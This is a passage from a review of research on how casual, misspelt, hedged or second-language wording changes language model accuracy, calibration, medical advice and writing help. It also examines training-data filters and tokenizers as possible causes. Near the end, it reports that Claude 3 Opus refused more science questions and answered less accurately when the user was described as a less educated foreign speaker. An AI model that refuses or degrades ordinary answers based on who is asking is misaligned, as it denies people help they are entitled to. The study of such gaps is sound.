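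Many of those failures occur because the typing error changes the correct answer. If 45 muffins become 54, the answer to the bakery problem changes from six boxes to eight, but the benchmark still marks "eight" wrong. Because such errors change the information in the question, the losses they cause are not part of the register gap. Hu and colleagues left numbers intact when they added typing errors, and their models lost only 1.9 points on average from swapped letters on GSM8K. The models and error rates also differed, so leaving numbers intact explains only part of the contrast.

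### Typing errors in second-language English

People who write in a second language also make typing errors. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the performance losses from second-language English and from typing errors add up. They used the rule-based Trans-EnV method to imitate beginning learners of English from eight first-language backgrounds, then added typing errors at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on six benchmarks.

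| GPT-5.2 on MMLU, accuracy in % | No typing errors | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 85.7 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 80.8 |
| Second-language English, French speakers (best) | 73.7 | 73.1 | 70.9 | 68.3 |
| Second-language English, Arabic speakers (worst) | 68.8 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 64.1 |
| Second-language English, average of eight | 70.4 | 69.8 | 67.8 | 66.0 |

Even severe typing errors in standard English lowered scores by less than five points, while second-language wording alone lowered them by 12 to 17. As with the earlier Trans-EnV results, some of the larger drop is probably due to information lost when the questions were simplified.

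Liu and colleagues define the interaction as

$$\delta=(\Delta_{\text{ESL}}+\Delta_{\text{typo}})-\Delta_{\text{both}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is a loss relative to clean standard English and ESL stands for English as a second language. If $\delta$ is zero, the losses simply add up. If it is positive, the combined loss is smaller than the sum, as when both changes break the same questions. For GPT-5.2 at the highest error rate, the separate losses are 15.3 and 4.9 points, which add up to 20.2. The combined loss is 19.7, so $\delta$ is about 0.5 points, or 0.005 on the article's scale from 0 to 1.

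But the article's text gives GPT-5.2 an interaction of about 0.108, more than twenty times as large. Averaging over the three error rates does not explain the discrepancy, because the result is almost exactly zero. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for the other three models (0.004 for Qwen, 0.013 for DeepSeek and 0.112 for Llama), so the figure for GPT-5.2 is probably a mistake.

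Llama's large interaction is doubtful too. Its clean score in the table, 69.2%, is identical to Qwen's. The lightest typing errors then appear to cost Llama 10.5 points in standard English but only 0.9 in second-language English. Writing $P$ for accuracy in each condition, the formula becomes

$$\delta=P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{ESL}}-P_{\text{typo}}+P_{\text{both}},$$

so any error in the clean score passes straight into $\delta$. If the 69.2 were a copying error and the true score were ten points lower, Llama's interaction would fall from about 11 points to 1. On MMLU, then, the two kinds of loss may simply add up for all four models. They also roughly add up on GSM8K, where the average interaction was 0.001, although individual results varied.

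In open-ended tasks, the effect of typing errors depended on how the benchmark scored answers. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows exact instructions, errors at the highest rate reduced GPT-5.2's score from 78.4% to 52.9%. On AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4o compared the response with a reference answer, the score fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. One mistyped requirement can probably make a response fail an exact check, but it may hardly affect a judgment of the whole answer. Second-language wording lowered scores more than typing errors did on AlpacaFarm, but less on IFEval.

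### Confidence in French answers

Noise could also make a model's confidence less trustworthy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence and accuracy in French, using 4,200 questions from seven tasks. Each question has an original version and two noisy ones, and the noisier version keeps all the changes from the milder one.

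Some questions lost apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), some lost accents ("ecole" for "école"), and the rest were given typing errors based on neighbouring keys on a French keyboard. At the higher noise level, about 5% of words were missing an apostrophe in the first group, and about 10% of words were changed in the other two. The researchers protected numbers and excluded some changes that would produce a different French word. Two language models screened every question, and three people checked a random sample of 210 as well as the questions that one of the models had not approved. Only four questions needed replacing.

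Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to its chosen option, which the researchers calculated from its internal scores. They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall into band $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that band. A model that is 80% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 10 points.

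| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noisier | ECE, original | ECE, noisier | ECE, noisier and adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 72.2 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4 | 77.1 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7 | 80.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4 | 61.1 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9 | 74.7 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 3.1 |

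Accuracy was 0.6 to 1.8 points lower on the noisier questions, and the drop was statistically significant only for the two smaller Qwen models. Typing errors lowered accuracy the most, by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

Noise barely changed calibration. The Gemma models were already badly calibrated on clean French, and noise made them only slightly worse. The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Yu and colleagues chose each model's constant using only clean questions, and the scaling worked almost as well on noisy ones. Scaling cannot change which option scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

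The overall figure can hide problems at particular confidence levels. When Qwen3-14B was between 40% and 50% confident, its accuracy was 50.9% on the original questions and 33.6% on the noisier ones, although its average confidence was about 46% on both. Most answers that changed from right to wrong were on questions where the model had originally given nearly equal probability to two options. Chatbots don't normally show users these probabilities, and the experiment did not test whether noise makes a model's stated confidence less reliable.

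### Reasoning and repair

In Brittlebench, step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly with word-level changes, although it gives a model a chance to work out what the user meant. These changes lowered the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning therefore reduced the loss from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points, or by about 15% (the article reports 17%). The comparison excludes questions for which the scoring program could not extract an answer, which may be one reason these losses are smaller than those in the main results.

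Other experiments disagree about whether reasoning reduces or increases the loss from typing errors. Hu and colleagues found that neighbouring-key errors lowered Qwen3-8B's score on 164 arithmetic questions by 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 points with it. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4, which lost an average of 9.3 points to such errors without reasoning and 14.7 with it across four benchmarks. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, so chance may account for part of the difference. The errors could also alter numbers in the arithmetic questions, which may have contributed because reasoning cannot recover a lost digit.

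GPT-5.4 is the newest OpenAI model in these typing tests. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and found that altered variables and symbols lowered its scores by 1.8 to 9.4 points. This suggests that small changes still affect newer models, although altered symbols in a scientific problem are not typing errors.

Correcting the text before the model reads it has also had mixed results. Yu and colleagues used LanguageTool, a grammar and spelling checker, and recovered about one to three fifths of the accuracy lost on the noisier French questions. But they accepted only corrections that restored an apostrophe or accents, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Those are exactly the errors they had introduced, so the method would probably recover less from real messages.

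Zhu and colleagues ran a spell-checker on English questions for Llama-3.1-8B. The spell-checker recovered some of the loss from neighbouring-key errors but made swapped letters more harmful, because it sometimes chose the wrong dictionary word. When the model corrected its own input, accuracy on a reading test fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. Zhang and Yu also found that rewriting users' messages lowered accuracy. A fluent but mistaken correction removes the misspelling that would have shown the model something was wrong.

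## Effects of wording on medical advice and writing help

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's answer with a stored one, so wording lowers the score only if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. A request for advice or for a draft has many acceptable answers, and wording can affect which of them a person gets. Suppose the patient with the kidney infection receives one of two replies. Both name a kidney infection as the likely cause, so both would get full marks on a multiple-choice question about her diagnosis. But one tells her to see a doctor today, and the other tells her to rest and see how she feels tomorrow.

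Even when each piece of advice is clearly right or wrong, a change in wording can alter a model's errors without changing its accuracy. For example, a model might advise 100 patients, 50 of whom need a doctor. If it wrongly tells 10 of those 50 to stay at home and wrongly sends 10 of the others to a clinic, its accuracy is 80%. If casual wording changes those errors to 15 and 5, accuracy is still 80%, but the model tells five more patients who need a doctor to stay at home.

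### Typing errors and exclamations in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a summary by GPT-4 and a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions that depend on the patient's sex, then altered each text in nine ways. They used Llama-3-8B to swap or remove the patient's gender, add hedges such as "kind of", or make the language more "colourful" with words such as "wow" and "really". A program made the other five changes, which included typing errors, extra spaces and all-lowercase text.

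GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the patients. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinic, or to have a test or referral. A model's advice can change between runs of the same text, so the researchers ran the originals again and subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining change in advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

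| Change to the text | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly advised to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedges | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only cases with a clinician's answer for comparison. The first two columns appear to be shares of all cases, so the difference between them is the change towards more care. If so, nearly all the changes in advice caused by lowercase text were towards staying at home, while most of those caused by typing errors were towards more care. The margins of error are about 2 to 5 points, so smaller differences in the table mean little.

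Lowercase text is the cleanest test because it removes almost no information. It did not measurably hurt performance when other researchers tested models on sorting short requests by purpose, but here it increased the share of patients wrongly advised to manage at home by 4.6 points. Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy did not change, so errors in the opposite direction must have become rarer, as in the example of the 100 patients. With extra spaces in the text, errors were about 7 points more common for female patients than for male patients.

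The same study also tested diagnosis, using 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology. Here the changes did lower accuracy, by about 7 points on average. The average loss was nearly the same when the model read the written case (7.5 points) as when it took part in a conversation of several turns (7.6), although the researchers conclude that conversation makes the problem worse. Different changes also led to similar losses. With written cases, accuracy fell by 8.0 points for capital letters, 7.7 for swapped gender and 7.0 for typing errors. Such different changes would not be expected to have such similar effects, so something that all the altered runs had in common may have contributed.

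In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) tested how untidy language affects diagnosis. They had a language model write 3,600 sets of three patient descriptions, with no noise, medium noise and heavy noise. They then trained three small, older models on clean descriptions and asked them to name the disease. BERT's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean text to 79.2% on heavy noise, and Flan-T5's fell from 97.1% to 87.1%.

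The "noise" here includes misleading details as well as typing errors. In one example, the clean description mentions irritated skin and dented nails, which point to psoriasis. The noisiest version adds itching, hives, pollen and a new cat, so a reader might reasonably suspect an allergy. The models had also never seen rambling text in training. The experiment shows that small classifiers can fail on unfamiliar, longer and partly misleading descriptions, but not whether patients who receive the right diagnosis still get worse advice about what to do next.

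### Would a person change the recommendation too?

A model's recommendation can reasonably change when a patient's message is reworded. "I think I might have a fever" is weaker evidence of a fever than "I have a fever", and a doctor may respond to it differently. Checking whether people would also change their advice between the two versions helps in judging the model's change.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) turned 200 cases into 800 texts. For 100 cases, they changed the patient's gender or rewrote the text in hedged or colourful language. They turned the other 100 into conversations between two copies of GPT-4, one playing the doctor and one the patient, and then into summaries of the patient's replies. Thirty-six medical students, described in the paper as clinicians, answered three yes-or-no questions about home care, clinic visits and tests. Three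 students read each text, and none saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med answered the same questions.

The students recommended home care about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and almost always recommended tests or other resources. For a health service, that difference could matter more than any effect of wording.

The study's main conclusion about wording is that gender and style influenced the models more than the students. The evidence for it is mutual information, which measures how much the answer to one version of a case reveals about the answer to the other:

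$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y).$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the answers to the original and altered versions, and $H$ is their entropy, a measure of how varied they are. Mutual information cannot exceed $H(X)$, so a reader who gives nearly the same answer to every case will score low, however consistent they are.

The models' lower mutual information scores do not establish that wording influenced them more than it influenced the students, because the models' answers on home care and tests hardly varied. A model that recommends home care in 2 of 100 cases and gives the same answers when the wording changes would score only 0.14 bits. Students who recommend home care in 40 of 100 cases, then withdraw 10 of those recommendations and make 10 new ones when the wording changes, would score 0.26 bits despite changing a fifth of their answers.

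For the conversations and summaries, Gourabathina and colleagues also counted how often recommendations changed, which is easier to interpret. After reading summaries, the students recommended home care over 30% more and resources about 20% less than after reading the original cases, while the models' average recommendations barely changed.

The students' changes in this part of the experiment may well be the reasonable response. The model playing the patient answered only what the model playing the doctor asked, so the summary could not include a worrying fact that never came up. A reader who then judges the case milder is responding to the information available. The models looked stable partly because they gave much the same recommendations whatever they read.

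The human comparison has limits. The students often disagreed, especially about the summaries, where agreement was slightly better than chance (a kappa below 0.21). Because different students read each version, some changes reflect differences between readers. The dataset also contains no correct recommendations, so it shows where people and models differ but not which served the patient better.

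### Hedged requests for emails and cover letters

Requests for writing help usually have no correct answer. In *It's How You Ask*, Katherine Van Koevering and Anjalie Field took 427 requests from WildChat (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters). GPT-4 rewrote each request in a hedged version, with more hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words such as "we" and "our", and a direct version with fewer of these. Earlier research associates the hedged style with women and the direct style with men, though many people of either sex use both.

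In one example, a user asked for help to "improve this introductory cover letter" for a sailing instructor. The hedged rewrite of the request includes the words "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up", and the direct rewrite begins "Compose an opening cover letter".

Three people compared 60 rewrites with the original requests, and for 57 of the rewrites, at least two of the three judged that the task was the same. They could count a task as preserved if it was only "somewhat similar", but 98 of the 180 ratings were "identical". The sample excluded prompts of more than 500 characters, so the check provides little evidence about them.

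In a second check, people rated how realistic each prompt seemed. Real prompts averaged 4.37 out of 5 and rewrites 3.84. Nearly all of the difference came from the hedged rewrites, which averaged 3.35, while the direct ones averaged 4.33. The experiment therefore compares fairly natural direct requests with noticeably artificial hedged ones.

The hedged versions also use these features unusually often. The hedged email requests averaged nine hedges each, compared with about three in the direct versions. In WildChat's full-sentence prompts, 5.1% had a hedge, 4.4% a collective word, 14.7% an expressive adjective and 0.66% a tag question. All four were even rarer in the survey of 1,000 chatbot users. A user who writes a single "maybe" might see a much smaller effect, or none.

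Van Koevering and Field sent the requests to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model. Replies to hedged requests tended to have shorter words and a lower reading level, most clearly in emails and job applications. GPT-4's emails were also shorter, but reply length otherwise rarely changed.

The researchers scored the formality of GPT-4's replies by comparing noun-like with verb-like words. Emails averaged 60.2 after hedged requests and 63.1 after direct ones, and job applications averaged 66.0 and 67.7. In the main text, the researchers also call the difference for resignation letters significant, but the appendix lists a p-value of 0.239, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

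The politeness of the replies did not differ significantly, although the hedged requests contained 7 to 60 times as much polite language. GPT-4 seems to have matched its politeness to the document. It could in principle do the same for formality, since a request and the requested letter have different readers.

One possible cause of the other differences is mirroring, in which a model copies the style of the prompt. Van Koevering and Field tested this by predicting features of the reply from the same features of the prompt, and they concluded that simple mirroring cannot account for the results. Prompt complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in reply complexity, and prompt style at most about 8% of the variation in reply style.

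That test is not decisive. The two kinds of request differed in formality by 15 points and the resulting emails by about 3, so mirroring would account for the whole gap if one fifth of any difference in the request carried over to the email. Mirroring could still explain little of the overall variation, because emails also differ in topic, purpose and length. A stronger test would check whether hedged requests still produce less formal replies than direct requests of equal formality. The researchers did test whether hedges and similar words carried over into the replies, and found that this carryover explained only part of a few differences.

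Some of the difference in formality may also come from text outside the letters. In the article's main example, the reply to "Let's compose an email together" opens with a friendly offer to help, while the reply to the direct request starts with the subject line. Van Koevering and Field do not report removing such openings before they measured the replies. An offer of help would make the whole reply less formal, but the email's recipient would never see it.

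### Names and the inside of the model

Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with one of the ten most common male or female names. The name had virtually no effect on the replies, but hedged wording still affected them. If models were treating hedges as a sign that the user is a woman, a woman's name might have had a similar effect.

They also gave a simple classifier the small Llama model's internal numbers at the fifth of its 28 layers. The classifier could tell hedged from direct requests 98.8% of the time and identify the gender of the name 71.7% of the time. Replacing the internal numbers for a hedged request with those for its direct version changed the model's next-word predictions most when done in the early layers.

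The simpler explanation that models respond to the words themselves fits the results at least as well as the article's suggestion that models may use style as a proxy for gender. A program that only looks for "maybe" and "isn't it?" could separate the two kinds of request, so a classifier's success does not show that the model has inferred anything about the user. The abstract places names and style in the same internal space, but the analysis describes them as largely independent, though both are strongest at the same layer. Whatever the mechanism, the result can still disadvantage women if they hedge more often.

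### Is a plainer reply a worse one?

Measures of word length and reading level cannot show which version of a text better serves its purpose. A plain email to colleagues may be better than an elaborate one, but a job application that sounds less assured could keep someone from getting an interview. Van Koevering and Field tested this on a small scale by having GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of letters it had written. It found no difference in the writers' competence in 67 pairs, chose the letter from the direct request in 25, and chose the one from the hedged request in 11. The sample contained no emails, and a model's ratings of competence may not match an employer's.

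With medical information, researchers can check whether a plain answer leaves out anything important. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 60 low-risk health questions, such as the age limits for a vaccine. It worded each question in 72 ways, in English or Chinese, in formal or colloquial language, and in wording that suggested high or low health literacy. It also varied the opening of the question and whether it cited a medical authority. The study tested Llama 3.3 70B and four models much newer than those in the other studies here: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus.

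GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, where higher is worse, and the scoring did not penalise simple language. Two medically trained people checked 230 answers and found no factual errors, so a test of accuracy would have shown no difference at all. The other scores did differ:

| Change in score (positive is worse) | Missing substance | Incompleteness | Lack of practical next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
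| Low instead of high health literacy | +0.117 | +0.099 | +0.078 |
| Colloquial instead of formal | −0.003 | −0.015 | −0.039 |

People whose questions suggested low health literacy got slightly less complete answers. The average score for missing substance rose by 0.117, as it would if about one answer in nine scored one point worse. The effect was in the same direction for all five models, but the choice of model could matter far more. Llama's average score was 2.95, compared with 2.16 for DeepSeek.

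Colloquial language alone did no harm to the answers, which were even slightly more practical. This suggests that newer models can answer a casually worded health question as fully as a formal one. Less technical and less structured wording did lower the quality of answers. However, Xu and colleagues say the high-literacy questions also had clearer contextual detail, so the high- and low-literacy versions may not have asked for quite the same thing. Someone who asks how bone-absorbing cells become active after menopause will naturally get more about the mechanism than someone who asks why older women's bones get weak.

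The researchers also collected 300 real health posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Models that omitted more in the controlled test also tended to omit more on these posts, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.87. These correlations are based on only ten points (five models in two languages).

A prompt telling models to keep the medical content constant and adapt only the language improved four models' average scores for missing substance by up to 0.18 points, but DeepSeek's average got slightly worse. The gap between users may not have narrowed even where the average improved, since answers to well-informed questions may also have improved.

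An answer can use plain language without leaving out substance, so a test of advice needs to score both plainness and missing substance. All the evidence that hedged requests produce less formal letters comes from older models, and these studies did not include the opinions of the letters' intended recipients.

### When the model is told who is asking

A prompt can also include a description of the user and leave the question unchanged. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 school science questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. All three models were less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or imperfect English.

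Those biographies mix description with wording. One introduces Jimmy from Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", while the educated native speaker is a Harvard neuroscientist who writes standard English. A drop in accuracy could come from Jimmy's education, his dialect or both. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also wrote pairs of biographies in very similar language that differed only in education. These are the results on the science questions, in percent correct:

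| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

With the language held nearly constant, describing the user as less educated reduced Claude's accuracy by 25.5 points for the user from Iran and 2.4 points for the user from the United States. This effect comes from how the user is described, so it is not part of the register gap. GPT-4 showed no significant effect. Llama did much worse with all four of these biographies, including the educated American's. Extra text alone does not explain this, because Llama scored slightly higher with six other biographies, adapted from those of real PhD students, than with none.

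Some of Claude's losses were refusals. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. But in some replies, Claude seems to have answered as the person in the biography instead of replying to that person. Asked about investments, it said in broken English that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". The prompt contained only the biography, the question and an instruction to choose one of the answers, so this confusion may account for part of the drop.

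The models date from 2024 or earlier, and few people give a biography before asking a science question. However, some chatbots now store facts about their users and draw on them in later conversations, so a model can receive a description of the user even when the question is in standard English. Testing each description with both standard and casual wording, as Van Koevering and Field did with names, would show how much the description and the wording each affect the answers.

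## Why scores change when only the wording changes

Rewording a question often changes a model's score, but the score alone does not show whether the model gave a worse answer or the test marked an equally good answer wrong. Suppose a model replies "6" to the exam version of the muffin problem and "she needs six" to the casual version, and the scoring program looks for the digit 6. The program marks the casual answer wrong although the model solved both versions. If the model had replied "8" to the casual version because it overlooked the nine muffins Maria already has, the lower score would reflect a worse answer.

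Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are actually right and $e$ the error that marking adds. For standard wording $S$ and another wording $P$, the measured gap is

$$(c_S+e_S)-(c_P+e_P)=\underbrace{(c_S-c_P)}_{\text{answers}}+\underbrace{(e_S-e_P)}_{\text{marking}}.$$

When rewording a benchmark changes its scores, the cause may be a change in the answers or in how accurately they are marked. Marking the same answers again by a more reliable method can separate these causes, because it changes only the marking. Worse answers do not necessarily mean that the model struggles with the new style, because the rewording may also have removed information from the questions.

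### Training text filtered towards edited prose

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it from the web. Developers first discard much of the web text, such as spam and repeated boilerplate, and many use an automatic quality filter to decide which pages to keep. If these filters keep edited prose more often than other kinds of writing, models train on less of those other kinds.

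In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3 (2020). The filter adds up weights for the words and short phrases on a page and converts the total into a probability that the page is "high quality". It learned the weights by comparing random web pages with books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had recommended, so in practice "high quality" means "similar to those three sources".

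The researchers ran the filter on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Among opinion articles, those with a first- or second-person pronoun scored about 5 percentage points lower than similar articles without one, and scores were about 9 points lower for each halving of length. Chat messages are usually short and full of "I" and "you", so they would be at a disadvantage on both counts. Topic mattered more, with articles about the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than articles about food.

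Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas also got higher scores, but each of these effects was small. Scores were one point higher where house prices were twice as high, and all the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained 14% of the variation. The scores were no guide to accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had much the same distribution.

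Many newer filters estimate educational value instead. A large model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learns to imitate the ratings. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web texts in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from one widely used filter, FineWeb-Edu, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and 7% of the texts, depending on the filter, failed before the rewrite but passed after it.

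This is the best evidence that such filters respond to style as well as content, although the rewriting may have fixed broken page layouts too. Part of the error seems to come from the large model that supplies the ratings. On 100 pages, human raters using the same criteria gave scores 0.77 points lower on average, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had chosen pages where the rewrite made a large difference.

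Dialect text is scarce even in lightly filtered training data. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an automatic classifier to search public training collections for African American English. The dialect made up 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered collection and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. These figures are rough, because native speakers checked some of the documents the classifier had picked and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Of 16 filters, 13 scored documents in the dialect lower than documents in mainstream English. The dialect documents were also about a third shorter on average, so length may explain part of the difference.

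Casual English is much more plentiful. The web collection that Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used for *Register Always Matters* contains about 314 billion tokens of forum discussion. They sorted the collection by register and trained small models on 100 billion tokens each. A model trained only on forum text did worse on nine standard benchmarks than models trained on descriptions, instructions or opinion pieces. Adding forum text to a mixture of the higher-scoring registers also lowered the average score. Because the total amount of training text was fixed, the forum text replaced some of the text from those registers.

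A developer who chose training data by these scores would leave out forum discussion. But none of the nine benchmarks contains questions in casual English, so the experiment could not detect whether forum text helps models answer them. Benchmarks written in one register can therefore steer developers towards training data in the same register. Deas and colleagues make a similar argument about dialect.

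Filtering is a plausible cause of the register gap, and a more convincing one for dialects than for casual English, but nobody has measured its contribution. None of these studies trained two models that differed only in their filter and then compared how much each model's score fell on reworded questions.

### A misspelt word in pieces

A model does not read letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, and the model looks up a set of learned numbers, a vector, for each token. Common words usually have a token of their own. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give this example:

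| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| a young swan | a / young / swan |
| a youneg swan | a / you / neg / swan |
| a young swan, deliberately split | a / y / oung / swan |

In the first row, the model receives the vector for "young", which reflects what it learned from that word in training. In the second, it receives the vectors for "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. It must then infer the intended word from these pieces and from neighbouring words such as "swan". Longer words can split in many ways. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "develoment" becomes "de / vel / oment", while "develfopment" becomes "dev / elf / op / ment".

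Models are good at working out what a misspelled word should be. Tsuji and colleagues gave them definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only the definitions that each model had answered correctly, then inserted a stray character into the most important word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, 93% for the 9-billion version and 95% for the 27-billion version.

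The third row of the table is a control, because it breaks up the word without misspelling it. The researchers used this control to look for neurons (single units inside the model) that responded to the error itself and not just to the extra token. When they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most, the smallest model's accuracy on misspelt definitions fell from 86% to 73%, but its accuracy on clean definitions fell even more, from 100% to 84%. The model therefore seems to handle typing errors with much of the same machinery it uses for ordinary reading, rather than with a separate spell-checker.

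In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models to isolate the effect of the tokenizer. The models had the same design, starting values and source of training text but different tokenizers. Noise in English text, which includes typing errors, spacing errors and lookalike characters, caused an average relative drop in accuracy of 15%, equivalent to a fall from 80% to 68%. The drop ranged from 10% to 19% across models.

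One of the 14 tokenizers, ByT5, splits text into bytes, which in ordinary English are single characters, so "youneg" differs from "young" by only one extra character. Its score still dropped by 0.14, though it should have lost far less than the others if broken tokens were the main problem. It did better on a separate set of English spelling and grammar errors, with a drop of 0.04 against an average of 0.11. Broken tokens therefore explain some of the damage from errors, but how much depends on the kind of error.

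In *TokSuite*, model size made little difference to how far scores fell under most types of change. The average drop over all types was 0.26 for models with 300 million parameters, 0.26 for those with 1 billion and 0.22 for those with 7 billion. Size mattered more for noise, which fits the finding that larger versions of Gemma 2 made better repairs.

A tokenizer's vocabulary also depends on the text used to build it. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web pages full of the typo "teh" may give it a token of its own, while one built from edited text probably will not. But tokenization cannot explain most of a gap due to register, because casual messages consist mainly of short, common, correctly spelt words, which tokenizers leave whole.

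### Knowledge tied to familiar phrasing

A model may store a fact together with the phrasing in which that fact usually appeared in its training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by training small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes used the numbers a model computes at the last token of each statement, rather than the model's answers. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96.

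The researchers then altered the statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, and the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They trained fresh probes on each altered set, so a low score would not simply mean that an old probe had failed to adapt. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, as in the ReDial experiment with African American English. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

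$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big\{-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big\},$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to each token $u_i$ after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

As perplexity rose, the probes got worse at separating true from false. The decline was steep for some models and very slight for others, such as Gemma-3-4B. It was at least as steep on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in the ordinary test, so a right answer to the standard wording does not guarantee that the model's knowledge of the fact will hold when the wording changes. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline with one type of probe. When the researchers instead asked the models whether each statement was true, larger models did slightly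 better.

Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the change in scores. Translation hardly raised perplexity, yet it lowered scores more than the other changes did. Scores were not reliably more stable on topics with more familiar wording. In ReDial, scores for two of three models fell more on dialect than on garbled standard text that was at least as unfamiliar.

Typing errors can remove the detail that makes a statement true or false, and inverting the word order changes which word comes last, the only position the probes measure. A lower score may therefore mean that the statement no longer contains the fact, or that the model represents it somewhere else. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unlike anything users would type. The results make it reasonable to hypothesize that a model's knowledge is tied to particular phrasings, but Haller and colleagues did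 not test casual English.

### A mathematical account of prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain in general terms why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors that a model computes for the two prompts at some layer, and let $\Delta h=h_1-h_0$. Let $\pi(y\mid h)$ be the probability that the model then gives to the right answer $y$. If the vectors are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

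$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}\,\Delta h.$$

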